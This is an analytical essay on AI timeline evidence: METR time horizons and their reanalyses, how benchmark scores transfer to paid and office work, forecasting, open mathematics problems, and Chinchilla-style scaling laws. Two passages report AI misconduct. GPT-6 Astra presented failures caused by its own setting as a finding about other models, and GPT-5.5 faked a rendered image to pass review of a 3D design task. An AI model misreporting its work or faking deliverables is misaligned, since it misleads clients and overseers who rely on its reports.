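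The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR was running out of hard tasks. To estimate where a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and plenty that it usually fails. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software engineering tasks in the set that would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress even at the recent pace. The human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain, since METR had measured only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. When it added Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

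On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with far longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold a year at the original rate.

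So horizons have kept growing at the fast pace. But the doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the January estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so it is poor evidence of further acceleration. As a rough check, the horizon in the table rises from 16 hours in March to a 40-hour week in September, which is 1.3 doublings in six months, or one every four and a half months. At the new rate it would have reached 51 hours by September, and at the old rate 29. The intervals are wide enough that the measurements are compatible with both rates.

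### Extrapolating to a month of work

Forecasters often ask when AI will be able to do a month of skilled work, because projects of that length begin to look like real research and engineering. A working year of 2,000 hours makes a month about 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach a month-long horizon in about 12 months, around March 2027. With a doubling time of seven months, it would take about 24 months, until early 2028.

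The whole difference comes from assuming that the pace since about 2024 will last. Whether it does depends on why progress sped up. The post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster rate to the expansion of reinforcement learning, and predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' computing power.

Such a prediction follows from the limit on how far a company can expand reinforcement learning by shifting training compute to it. A company that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can multiply that amount by ten while raising its total by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning takes half the total, another tenfold increase means multiplying the whole budget by five and a half. Growth could still continue through larger budgets or better methods. The November figure does not clearly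 show that the slowdown has begun. Even while predicting one, *METR Time Horizons* said the current rate suggested AGI within about three years, as a median estimate.

The measurements cannot show whether the trend will continue, because a trend like this can stay smooth until shortly before it slows. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which eventually rises even faster. METR did not try to fit an S-shaped curve, which levels off. The early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would imply very different ceilings.

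The date also depends heavily on the starting point, which is uncertain. If the true horizon in March was 8.5 hours, the low end of the interval for Mythos Preview, AI would reach a horizon of a working month after 15 months at the fast rate and 30 at the slow one. If it was 55 hours, AI would get there after 6 or 11 months. These estimates assume a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, as in the example with the curve above, reaching a working month at 80% success would take two more doublings, which add 7 months at the fast rate and 14 at the slow one.

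### What the reanalyses found

METR uses a straight line, and so assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the line with a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI, and checked how well each version predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. The flexible curve did better on all 12 of their measures, mostly because it improved the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

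The curve is mostly close to straight, but it is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same space on METR's chart.

Despite this criticism, Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours, the rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight line seems to have averaged out the flat stretch, and its chart may track ability better than it tracks task length. The rise of recent years is therefore unlikely to be due to that stretch alone.

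The worry is greater for the future, because the curve may not stay straight for tasks longer than those METR had. If it were flat again between a week and a month, models might cross that range quickly and seem to leap ahead. If it were steep there, progress would seem to stall. The earlier extrapolation from 16 hours to 167 almost entirely covers task lengths for which Nguyen and Fithian had no data.

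A second reanalysis examines the estimates of how long humans need for each task, which METR treats as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for the small number of attempts behind each estimate, tasks that nobody completed, and failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

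This contrast arises because if every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor as well, which moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The line's height still affects forecasts. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves the date for a month-long horizon by about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one.

An error that grew with task length would change the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which the public data cannot rule out. The long tasks would then take a typical professional longer than the recorded times. Recent models would have longer horizons than METR reports, while early ones would not, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

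Other critics object to the tasks more than to the statistics. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark isn't designed well enough for its current role as an indicator of AI progress. METR partly agrees. It says its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, whereas much real work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. It suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, not someone who already knows the code. It also expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, although the other domains it has examined showed similar exponential trends.

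Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap by comparing benchmark horizons at 80% success with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios need caution because Naam did not have measured horizons for the models and inferred them from their scores on Epoch's capability index. A constant gap would only delay the trend, and a 33-fold gap would delay it by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the fast rate.

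He also found that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's trend implied. If that pattern held, it would matter more than his other finding, because the delay would lengthen every month and a forecast based on the benchmark trend would have the wrong slope as well as the wrong starting point. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish this, but they test the assumption the extrapolation depends on most.

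### METR's judgment tasks

A program can check the results of nearly all the tasks behind the trend. These are also the tasks on which developers can most easily use reinforcement learning, which needs a grade for each attempt. Epoch AI similarly notes that the acceleration it found in other measures was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and may not extend to work that is harder to check.

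For the November update, METR therefore added tasks that require judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers, who design such evaluations themselves, scored the results. They considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

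Models have still improved at the first task, designing evaluations. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". This rating is slightly at odds with the finding that none of the designs was useful, and Faisal's harsher summary is that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. These assessments are compatible if a design can be nearly acceptable as a piece of work and still contain nothing an experienced team would want to run.

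These results fit what METR had seen inside the companies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in reimplementing existing software or searching for security flaws. The agents were much weaker at work that required strategic judgment or anticipating an adversary.

Two ratings a year apart are too few to establish a trend, so they don't show that judgment isn't improving, or that it is improving at the same pace as coding. Measuring a time horizon also requires a clear success or failure on each attempt and a human time for each task, and a panel's opinion of a research design doesn't obviously provide either. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is often sceptical of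 claims about rapid AI progress, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results, but said that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

The trend is strong evidence about how soon AI will be able to write and debug the code for experiments, which is close to what METR measures. It is weak evidence about how soon AI will be able to decide which experiments are worth running, because that work is less like METR's tasks and researchers may wait months to learn whether they chose well.

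### Why no horizon marks the automation of research

To get a date from the trend, forecasters have to choose the horizon at which AI could take over research. Forecasts based on horizons, such as those of the AI Futures Project, depend heavily on this choice. The table extends the earlier calculation, starting from 16 hours in March 2026, to three possible thresholds.

| Threshold at 50% success | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
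|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | March 2027 | early 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | April 2028 | April 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | April 2029 | March 2032 |

Moving the threshold from a month to a year delays the date by 13 months at the fast rate and 25 months at the slow one. Either delay is at least as long as the one caused by switching from the fast rate to the slow one with the threshold at a working month. No experiment has shown which row is right, and there is an argument that the lower rows don't describe real tasks.

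Cotra, who works at METR, points out that long projects divide more easily than short ones. Nobody could usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long project splits fairly well, and companies always divide work that takes years. If most large projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each, AI that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others carrying out the parts. The time horizon needed for large projects would then be quite short.

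But succeeding "consistently" requires much higher reliability than a 50% horizon implies. Suppose a project has ten parts that must all succeed. With a 50% chance of success on each part, the whole project succeeds about one time in a thousand, and even with 95% it succeeds only 60% of the time. Automatic tests between the parts would help a great deal, since agents could find a failure and try again. They would help least with the parts of research that rely heavily on judgment, where a failure may go unnoticed.

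Cotra doubts that the division would fully work. People on a long project benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole that written records do not capture. She suggests that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without this sense to finish it might itself take two months. She also describes a colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the hours one person would spend. On that scale, a project that many people can share counts as shorter than one where everyone must wait for a single insight.

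## Whether test scores carry over to open-ended work

A record score or a long time horizon supports an early date for AGI only if the ability behind it also appears outside the test. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test's scores reflect the ability that people use them to judge. For example, a written driving exam can be a valid test of whether someone knows the rules of the road but is a poor test of whether they can drive, even if every question is fair.

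A model with a high score on FrontierMath can almost certainly solve hard mathematics problems that have definite answers, but the score is weak evidence that the model could run a research project. Short timelines depend on whether it could.

### How scores come apart from ability

If test questions or answers end up in a model's training text, the model can recall them instead of working them out. Researchers call this contamination. A recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem details from memory.

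A developer can also raise a score without any leak, by training a model for whatever the test rewards. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned to appeal to voters on LMArena, a site where users pick the better of two anonymous answers. That version ranked second, while the one Meta released to the public ranked 32nd. The votes measured how much people liked the answers, which is easier to improve than ability.

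Designers also favour tasks that a program can mark, which in mathematics usually means problems with a short final answer. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) instead tested leading models on the new problems from that year's US Mathematical Olympiad, with experts marking the full written proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% and every other model scored under 5%, although several did very well in short-answer contests. The gap closed quickly, and by July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were writing proofs at gold-medal standard for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

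Finally, a test usually supplies details that a worker would have to find out or decide. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra had to carry out on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models rather than as its own mistake. A benchmark would normally fix this limit in its instructions, so it would not reveal this weakness.

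Testing a model on new questions can show whether the old ones leaked and, to some extent, whether the model was trained to the test. It does little to fix a narrow choice of tasks, because new questions of the same kind leave out the same parts of the work.

### Paid projects

The Remote Labor Index tests this transfer more directly by giving AI agents projects that clients paid freelancers to do. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it with the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, its 240 projects come from 23 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. The designers keep 230 of the projects private to keep them out of AI training data.

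An agent receives the client's brief and files. Human reviewers compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

At the benchmark's launch in late 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Reviewers found amateurish quality in 45.6% of the failed projects and missing or unfinished work in 35.7%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) compares that figure with roughly 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

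The original automation rate of 2.5% was some of the best evidence that benchmark scores did not carry over to paid work, but it no longer is. The rate rose to 41.3% in about a year, an increase of 3.3 units in log-odds. If the log-odds kept rising at that pace, the rate would reach 90% after another nine or ten months.

That extrapolation calls for caution because some of the early rise must come from a one-time improvement in the agents' equipment. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety raised the limit to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave agents up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until it found the work acceptable or the money ran out.

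The results also matter for time horizons, which are based on the assumption that tasks are harder for AI when they take people longer. On these projects, success rates did not fall as human working time rose. Agents failed at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. So even with an accurate forecast of when AI will reach a month-long horizon in software, we would not know which month-long projects in other fields it could do.

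Freelance projects are still easier to automate than whole jobs. The benchmark excludes work that involves talking to clients or takes a long time to evaluate. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed this benchmark and two similar ones and concluded that even high scores would not imply the automation of whole digital professions, because the tasks are too self-contained. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page also rates the benchmark "not enough info", which is common. In a batch of eight reviews that Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026, one benchmark was rated "verified", three were rated "flawed", and four did not provide enough information to judge.

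### Work inside an office

Epoch AI's researchers tried to include the context that benchmarks leave out by testing models on 11 tasks from the researchers' own jobs, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The models had to gather the background information and use the tools themselves, and the researchers judged the results by the standards they apply to employees.

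In October 2026 the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had handed it in. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a style from examples. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), and none of the six met the employee standard.

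A standard of this kind hides progress until a model meets it. A model that improved from 30% to 90% of the requirements would still fail, and someone would have to find and fix the mistakes. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing such tasks repeats the selection problem of benchmark design, because if researchers drop each task that AI masters, AI will always appear unable to do the tasks that remain.

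Even so, the same model completed 41.3% of the freelance projects but none of Epoch's tasks to the required standard. The most likely explanation is that a freelance brief already contains most of the context, whereas an employee has to know what colleagues want. Mollick (2026) came to a similar view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* after using the model before its release. He called it "almost" AGI, defined to cover only intellectual work at a computer, and found that its remaining weaknesses were no longer simple errors and had become harder to describe.

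### Forecasting science and world events

Researchers also need a sense of which ideas will work. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for this with CUSP, a set of 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. The paper scored each model on advances from after that model's training data ended. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4, the newest of the six.

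| What the model had to do | Score from guessing | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a specific advance would happen by a given date | 50% | 49.1% |
| Pick which of four approaches would achieve it | 25% | 79.2% |
| Propose a method of its own | – | 5.0 out of 10 |
| Predict the month in which the advance would become public | – | 9.5 months late on average |

So GPT-5.4 usually recognised the right approach but did no better than chance at predicting whether the advance would happen. The methods it proposed scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the ones scientists went on to use. In a smaller experiment with 500 of the advances, Wu and colleagues let models search for material published before the cutoff. The models' forecasts improved, but large errors remained.

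CUSP also has problems with construct validity. Its yes-or-no questions concern very specific claims, some of them altered to be false. One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of opioid strengthens pain relief in mice without worsening its effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no to the true version and yes to an altered one, and a specialist might well have done the same. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on advances from *before* its training data ended, some of which it had probably read about, so the questions seem too hard even in hindsight to measure foresight well.

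The late dates are also partly due to the design. Every advance in the set had happened by March 2026, so a prediction could be many years too late but only slightly too early. Even a sensible forecaster would seem biased toward late dates on such a set, because it leaves out all the advances that are taking longer than expected.

AI has done much better on questions about world events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares teams of professional forecasters with AI systems, or bots, on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question between May and August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but it had been 20 points a year before that.

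Metaculus calculates these points from the probabilities that each side gave to what actually happened:

points = 100 × ln(professionals' probability / bots' probability)

If the bots gave the actual outcome a 50% chance, a lead of 20 points means the professionals gave it 61%, and a lead of 0.26 points means they gave it 50.1%.

Success at forecasting is better evidence of transfer than a mathematics score, because nobody can check a forecast on the day it is made, so a bot can't keep trying until an answer passes. But each question has a definite answer within months, and developers can test their bots on thousands of old questions whose answers they know. A decision about which research programme to fund may never be shown so clearly to be right or wrong, since nobody learns what the rejected programmes would have found.

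### The argument from slow learning

Some sceptics think that no number of such results would amount to AGI. They define general intelligence as the ability to learn new things quickly from little experience, and argue that current systems have learned a vast set of skills very inefficiently.

DeepMind built AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated recorded human games, then needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of practice against itself to reach the top league. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, less than 1/2,500 of AlphaStar's total. Human players could study AlphaStar's habits and adapt between matches, while AlphaStar did not change.

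On this view, slow learning will also keep AI from doing most jobs, because jobs keep changing and research changes most of all. Developers can't always make up for slow learning with more data. For example, there are very few recordings of psychotherapy sessions or private business negotiations.

The comparison with AlphaStar is weaker evidence about timelines than it seems. A company can train a model once and then run many copies of it, so where data or automatic practice is plentiful, slow learning mainly makes training more expensive. Language models can also use new information within a task without further training, which AlphaStar could not do in the same way. The important question is whether they can learn enough during a task to handle an unfamiliar project.

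There is little evidence on whether test scores carry over to open-ended work. Models struggled to learn from earlier attempts on Epoch's EBR-bench. Mantell and Stewart report that in another strategy game, Slay the Spire, the best models went in six months from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. That improvement could be due to the better models developers released during those months, rather than to any single model learning the game by playing it.

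### Open problems in mathematics

Language models have now produced a number of ideas in mathematics that are both new and correct. As late as 2025, sceptics could point out that they had produced hardly any in any field. Open problems are a good test because they have no known answer that could have leaked into the training data, and nobody chose them to suit the abilities of current models.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2*n* pairs, because almost every point has four neighbours at that distance. Erdős found arrangements that do slightly better. He conjectured that none does much better, meaning that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs falls below *n* to that power once *n* is large enough. The Decoder (2026) reports in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of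 automated reasoning...* that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model refuted the conjecture by proving that, for at least one such exponent, ever larger arrangements keep exceeding the limit, and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, is about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models proved it in October 2026, and OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. One of them is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, which mathematicians had proved in three dimensions only the year before.

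These achievements differ in kind, because a model might refute a conjecture with one clever construction, but a proof of local smoothing has to cover every case. Together they make it very hard to argue that AI can only reproduce what is in its training text. Todd reports that in September 2026 AI also seems to have solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, one of seven Millennium Prize problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Formal validation could take several years.

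Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of this rank by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was about 2054. FrontierMath scores and results on open problems rose in the same year. Within mathematics, then, test scores were a better guide to original work than most experts believed.

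### Whether mathematics is a special case

Mathematics is unusual in that anyone with the right training, or a program such as Lean, can check a proof. This helps an AI system in training, where every attempt can get a reliable grade, and when it searches for an answer.

Suppose a system has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and its attempts are independent. With a perfect checker, the chance of finding a solution in 3,000 attempts is

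1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Without a checker, the system would have to submit one of its attempts at random, and would be right one time in a thousand. A checker that accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones would pass about three correct answers and thirty wrong ones, so an answer picked at random from those it passes still has only about a 9% chance of being right.

The Center for AI Safety ran into this problem when it tried to replace human reviewers of freelance work with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its pass rate for four older agents matched the human reviewers', then tried it on newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%, so at least 65% of the projects the judge accepted had failed human review. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic images of it. It made a crude model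 and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. Detecting this requires opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI judges still do unreliably.

However, a checker does not supply ideas. No feasible number of random attempts would produce a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, so the models must have become good at choosing which lines of argument to pursue. Some of that judgment may carry over to other fields. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives examples outside mathematics, including solutions to two open problems in black hole physics and the design of three working electronic devices.

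But people can check these results too, by following a calculation or switching on a device. Problems in mathematics also come with a precise statement and wide agreement on their importance, while a research team has to decide what to work on, often with much less information. Companies also announce the problems their models solve but seldom say how many others they tried, so readers can't calculate a success rate. FrontierMath Erdős will provide one because it uses a fixed list of open problems.

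AI has therefore become capable across a wide range of work with checkable results, which includes most programming and a good deal of science and engineering. The evidence is mixed for work that is hard to check. AI has nearly caught up with professional forecasters and can complete many freelance projects, but it falls short on Epoch's office tasks and METR's judgment tasks.

### Results that would change minds

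Sceptics would be most persuaded by results from research in which AI chose the questions. Suppose a laboratory gave AI agents and a team of good human researchers the same broad goal and computing power, and let each group choose its own experiments. After a year, experts would judge how useful the findings were without knowing which group had produced them. If the agents did as well as the people, it would be hard to argue that their skill is limited to problems with a checkable answer. That result would also answer much of the argument from slow learning, because a year of research keeps producing situations that nobody prepared for.

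Such an experiment would be slow and expensive. A cheaper test would be to keep Epoch's current set of tasks, including any that AI masters, and see when a model can do most of them as well as an employee.

A growing gap between test scores and performance on open-ended work would most weaken the case for short timelines. If scores on mathematics and coding kept rising through 2027 while models still could not plan a usable experiment, the main route from today's tests to automated research would look blocked. A plateau in the Remote Labor Index would also weaken the case, especially if the remaining failures came from poor taste and misunderstanding what the client wanted.

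The likelihood ratio gives a rough idea of how far such results should move a forecast. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a model will do most of Epoch's current tasks to standard by the end of 2027 if ability transfers broadly, and a 30% chance if it does not. Success would then multiply the odds of broad transfer by 2.7, and failure would divide them by 3.5. With these illustrative numbers, failure would shift the odds slightly more than success would, because people who expect broad transfer give success an 80% chance, while sceptics give failure only a 70% chance.

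## Scaling laws: what they say and what they leave out

Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to many finished training runs and use to estimate how well a larger run will turn out. Forecasters who expect AGI soon rely on them heavily because they apply to models that nobody has trained yet, whereas benchmarks record what existing models can do.

"Scaling still works" can mean that pretraining error keeps falling along the same curve as before, that reinforcement learning improves models along its own predictable curve, or that a finished model scores higher when it uses more computing power to answer. Any of these could be true while the others were false, and the three kinds of scaling differ greatly in cost.

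### Prediction error

During pretraining, a model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 10% gives 2.30, and 100% gives 0. A model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text. An average of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

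Loss falls smoothly largely because it averages so many predictions. When a model learns a rule of grammar or a historical date, its predictions improve for only a tiny fraction of tokens. Larger models learn more of these things, and the gains add up to a steady decline even if models learn each one suddenly. Averaging doesn't explain the particular shape of the curve, for which theorists have proposed several explanations.

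### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. They found that if developers choose the model's size well and have enough text, then

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, about a million times. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude, and the model's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly mattered.

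If the formula always held, the loss would eventually fall to zero. That is impossible because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend had to flatten at some point, but they saw no sign of flattening in their data.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. The industry broadly followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

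Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They traced their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it gradually so that the model settles by the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run, so a model measured partway through had a higher loss than it would have had if its schedule had ended there. Most of their models were also much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

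To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. It had a quarter of the parameters, 70 billion, and more than four times the text, 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Their formula for the loss is

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

- **N** is the number of parameters, and **D** is the number of training tokens.
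- **E**, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text.
- **A** and **B**, estimated at 406.4 and 410.7, set how much loss comes from the model's limited size and the limited amount of text.

For Chinchilla, the formula gives a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. For Gopher, it gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Gopher's larger size lowers its predicted loss by 0.03 relative to Chinchilla's, but its smaller amount of training text raises it by 0.09.

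### What ten times the compute buys

More compute can only remove the part of the loss above E, called the reducible loss. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. The effect of extra compute follows in four steps, writing α for 0.34 and β for 0.28:

1. With a fixed budget, making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less text.
2. At the best split, this trade gains nothing. The loss saved by the larger model equals the loss added by having less text, so αA / N^α = βB / D^β.
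3. The two parts of the reducible loss therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows. Combining this with C ≈ 6ND, both fall in proportion to C^−αβ/(α+β).
4. The exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154.

Using ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30% (10^−0.154 ≈ 0.70). Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.154) ≈ 90).

These figures are sensitive to small errors in the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of the training runs from the colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original constants fitted the data poorly. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published constants worse. The reported margins of error were also so narrow that achieving them would have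 required about 600,000 training runs.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for parameters (α) | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for text (β) | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for compute | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss removed by 10 times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | about 90 times | about 50 times |
| Estimated floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |

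With the new constants, the best ratio is about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla. Their original constants implied about 70. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the reducible loss halves roughly every three years with either set of constants.

The two fits differ more in how much further the loss could fall. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.25 with the original constants but 0.16 with the new ones, because the new estimate of irreducible loss is higher. Nobody can measure irreducible loss directly, so estimates of it depend on the formula chosen.

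A good fit to past runs doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in their data, so projections from their smallest models differed from those from larger ones. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's formula with a newer one on a large set of training runs. Both fit almost perfectly, with R² above 0.99, but when extrapolated to bigger models, the older formula had about three times the error. At the farthest extrapolation, the two did about equally well.

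### From loss to ability

These formulas don't show how low a model's loss must be before it can do algebra or plan an experiment. The estimated losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 3%, but Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Nobody could have worked out the difference in scores from the difference in losses without testing similar models.

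Important improvements can also barely change the average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on getting a step of reasoning right, and a new model gives the correct token a probability of 90% instead of 10%. Its loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but its average loss falls by 0.0002. Better prediction of web-page boilerplate could easily lower the average loss by more.

Researchers have disagreed about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks, including arithmetic, on which small models did little better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities "emergent" and argued that nobody could have predicted them from the smaller models' scores. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of the jumps came from the scoring method.

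Steady improvement can look like a sudden jump when a test counts only fully correct answers. If a model doing addition gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 95%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many jumps turned into smooth curves when they gave partial credit.

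Their explanation is convincing for tasks like this, but someone who needs the whole sum to be right still sees a jump. The same applies to long projects whose many parts must all succeed, so agents could become useful for them quite suddenly. To predict when, a forecaster would need to know how reliable the agents must be, as well as the trend in compute.

Later methods predict benchmark scores in two stages. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta used small models to predict the loss on the correct answers to a science test, then fitted an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into the share of questions answered correctly. The method extrapolated across four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the largest model's score.

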